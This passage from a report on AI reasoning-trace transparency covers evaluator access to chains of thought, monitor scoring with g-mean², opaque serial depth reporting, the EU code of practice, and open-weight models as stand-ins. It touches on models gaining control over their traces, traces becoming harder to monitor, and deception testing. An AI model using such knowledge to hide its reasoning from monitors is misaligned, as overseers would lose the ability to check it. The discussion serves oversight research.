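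This is the best reason not to make all raw traces public. It is a weaker reason to withhold a small random sample from a researcher who has agreed to keep it confidential, because customers would never see those traces. It also does not justify concealing how the company trained the traces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, says that rewarding good reasoning steps might be the right approach to safety even if it makes traces harder to monitor. Some developers may therefore have good reasons to train on traces, and readers need to know which ones did.

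### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

A company can show outside evaluators material that it withholds from the public. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries protect such material with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. A company can also let evaluators run specified analyses on its servers without giving them the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably deal with the security risks, but that they take staff time.

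A developer can also report measurements and keep the traces. In the Astra system card, OpenAI scores how well a monitor detects particular behaviour from a trace with a measure called g-mean², which is

true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero. The same formula would suit verdicts in a search, where a model that calls every state dead would also score zero. In the earlier trace about making 17, the model judged all three dead states correctly but only one of the two live ones, so it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is lower than its overall accuracy of 80%. Developers could publish this score for a standard set of puzzles without revealing any text, but it would then become a target for training, as visible traces would.

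Redwood Research proposes a similar arrangement for architecture. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, meaning how much successive computation a model can do without passing anything through text, and third parties would verify the reports. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough for this, without access to the architecture itself. The reports would cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. This would help readers of traces judge how much of a search a model could carry out without writing it down.

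Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the talk about private verification is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This objection applies at least as well to search, which has no agreed test. Because Apple's River Crossing puzzles were in a public paper, a critic could point out that some were impossible. If a company and one evaluator had run the same test in private, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

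The best compromise is probably to keep the traces confidential and publish everything else: the scoring code, the number of attempts, all the results and, once testing is over, the puzzle generators. Other researchers could then find flaws in the test without seeing the traces. They would still have to rely on the evaluator to confirm that the code had scored the traces correctly, so a second evaluator should score part of the sample independently.

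### What laboratories ask for and report

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper, has about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. As TNW points out, they include both Jakub Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, who took different sides in the September dispute over Astra. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

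Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if traces become less informative during training. They suggest measuring, among other things, how well a model reasons without writing and whether changing the trace changes the answer. Both measurements would help to test a claim about search. But their aim is to catch misbehaviour, and an incomplete trace can be enough for that because one incriminating sentence may reveal a plan. Someone testing for search also needs the trace to include the candidates the model rejected.

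OpenAI followed much of this advice for Astra. Astra's system card has a long section on monitorability, with methods, limitations and unflattering results. Astra's traces are often shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and more often empty, and they frequently leave out evidence that a monitor needs. OpenAI also discloses that it is "fairly confident" that no significant training pressure came from grading the traces directly, and that Astra's control over its traces grew during reinforcement learning.

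The card is much less informative about how Astra generalises. In the three-paragraph section on data and training, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes", which is close to a claim that they search. OpenAI does not say there which kinds of problem it used in reinforcement learning, what the rewards were or how the base model performs. The monitorability section comes closest to addressing how Astra generalises. It includes tasks with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and a monitor reads the trace and tries to identify the steps that the model took. This tests whether the trace shows those steps, but not whether the model considered other approaches and rejected them for good reasons.

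OpenAI could probably supply more without much new work. The card charts how some kinds of reasoning changed during training, so the company can evaluate checkpoints and could test them on puzzles too. OpenAI also has a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, but wrote in September that it had no plans to offer it. Customers therefore have to compare answers with and without a trace less directly.

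Outside evaluators had more access than customers do, but only briefly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. It warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the testing period was short. The UK AI Security Institute could read the raw reasoning and found it compressed but mostly understandable. It also measured how long a task, in human working time, Astra could complete without a trace, but ran out of time to test how well Astra could be monitored on long tasks that use tools.

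In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. If that also happens to paying customers, the summaries they collect may be a biased sample, because a task's length affects whether it gets a summary. The Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, which makes early and longer access to raw traces more valuable.

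### What the EU code requires

The European Union has turned some of these requests into formal commitments in a code of practice. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still offers the text of 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list of signatories. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were to begin on 2 August 2026.

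The relevant chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only the most advanced models and their "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Its main provisions on access and reporting are as follows.

| Subject | Commitment | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Traces after release | Adequate free access to the most capable version and, if available, its chains of thought | Independent evaluators that the company selects |
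| Formal evaluations | Access to activations, chains of thought and relevant training data, as appropriate; 20 business days is usually suitable | Internal teams and outside evaluators |
| Training | A high-level description of the method and data | The AI Office, part of the Commission |
| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | The AI Office |
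| Public reporting | A summary where necessary for dealing with systemic risk, without sensitive commercial information | Everyone |

Exceptions apply to models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

On paper, the first two rows would provide much of the package in the worked request. The code also protects evaluators by barring companies from training on the inputs or outputs of their tests without permission. Under its rules for access after release, companies may normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. They argue that its wording allows several standards, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

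A university group that wanted to test for search would also have to connect its work to a systemic risk. It could make a reasonable case, because the code lists long-term planning and the ability to learn new tasks among the sources of such risks. But the group would still lack the base model. The access rules mention the version with the fewest safety measures, such as one that complies with every request, and that version would normally have already gone through reasoning training.

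The five random samples are too few for this purpose. If five traces show no fault, up to 45% of all traces could still have one, by the formula above. The code lists completions and trajectories as examples of what a sample may contain, so it is not entirely clear whether a company must include the hidden trace. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it receives the company's report without redactions except where national security law requires them. The code could therefore let the AI Office test whether a model has learned to search, but the public gets only the summary, which offers little evidence on that question.

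### What open-weight models can stand in for

While they wait for access to closed models, researchers can use open-weight ones to check whether a test works, by training a small model to use a known shortcut and seeing whether the test detects it. They can also estimate how much summaries leave out. If an open-weight model's traces contain 1,000 abandoned branches and a second model's summaries of those traces mention 120 of them, the summaries omit 88%. A closed model's summaries might omit roughly the same share if its developer uses a similar summariser.

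One clear counterexample from an open-weight model is also enough to refute a general claim. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, learned to check its work and change approach without an explicit search algorithm, which refuted the claim that models need one to do so. Showing that a particular closed model works the same way is much harder.

Differences in training are the main obstacle to applying findings from open-weight models to closed ones. The training choices that Pachocki and colleagues studied, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, affect how much a model needs to write and how well it controls its trace. An open-weight model trained differently from a closed one may need to write out a search that the closed model can do in its activations. Deleting a failed branch from the trace could then change the open-weight model's next move but not the closed model's.

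One model's traces can be a poor guide to another's, even when both models come from the same company. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a trace, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve competition mathematics problems that take people up to 3.6 minutes, while its successor, Astra, could solve problems that take people up to 30.9 minutes. If Sol's traces are a poor guide to Astra's, those of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released more than a year before Astra, are probably a worse one.

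Developers who release a model's weights also don't necessarily release its training data, so a researcher can inspect every activation and still not know which puzzles the model was trained on. A smaller model whose whole training set is public may therefore be better for studying unfamiliar problems than a stronger one with only its weights available.

Before relying on a stand-in, researchers should compare the two models on everything they can measure from outside: accuracy at each depth, accuracy without a trace, and how fast token counts rise with the number of dead ends. Large differences are a good reason not to use the stand-in. Close agreement makes it more plausible that findings about one model apply to the other, but two models can produce the same results by different methods.
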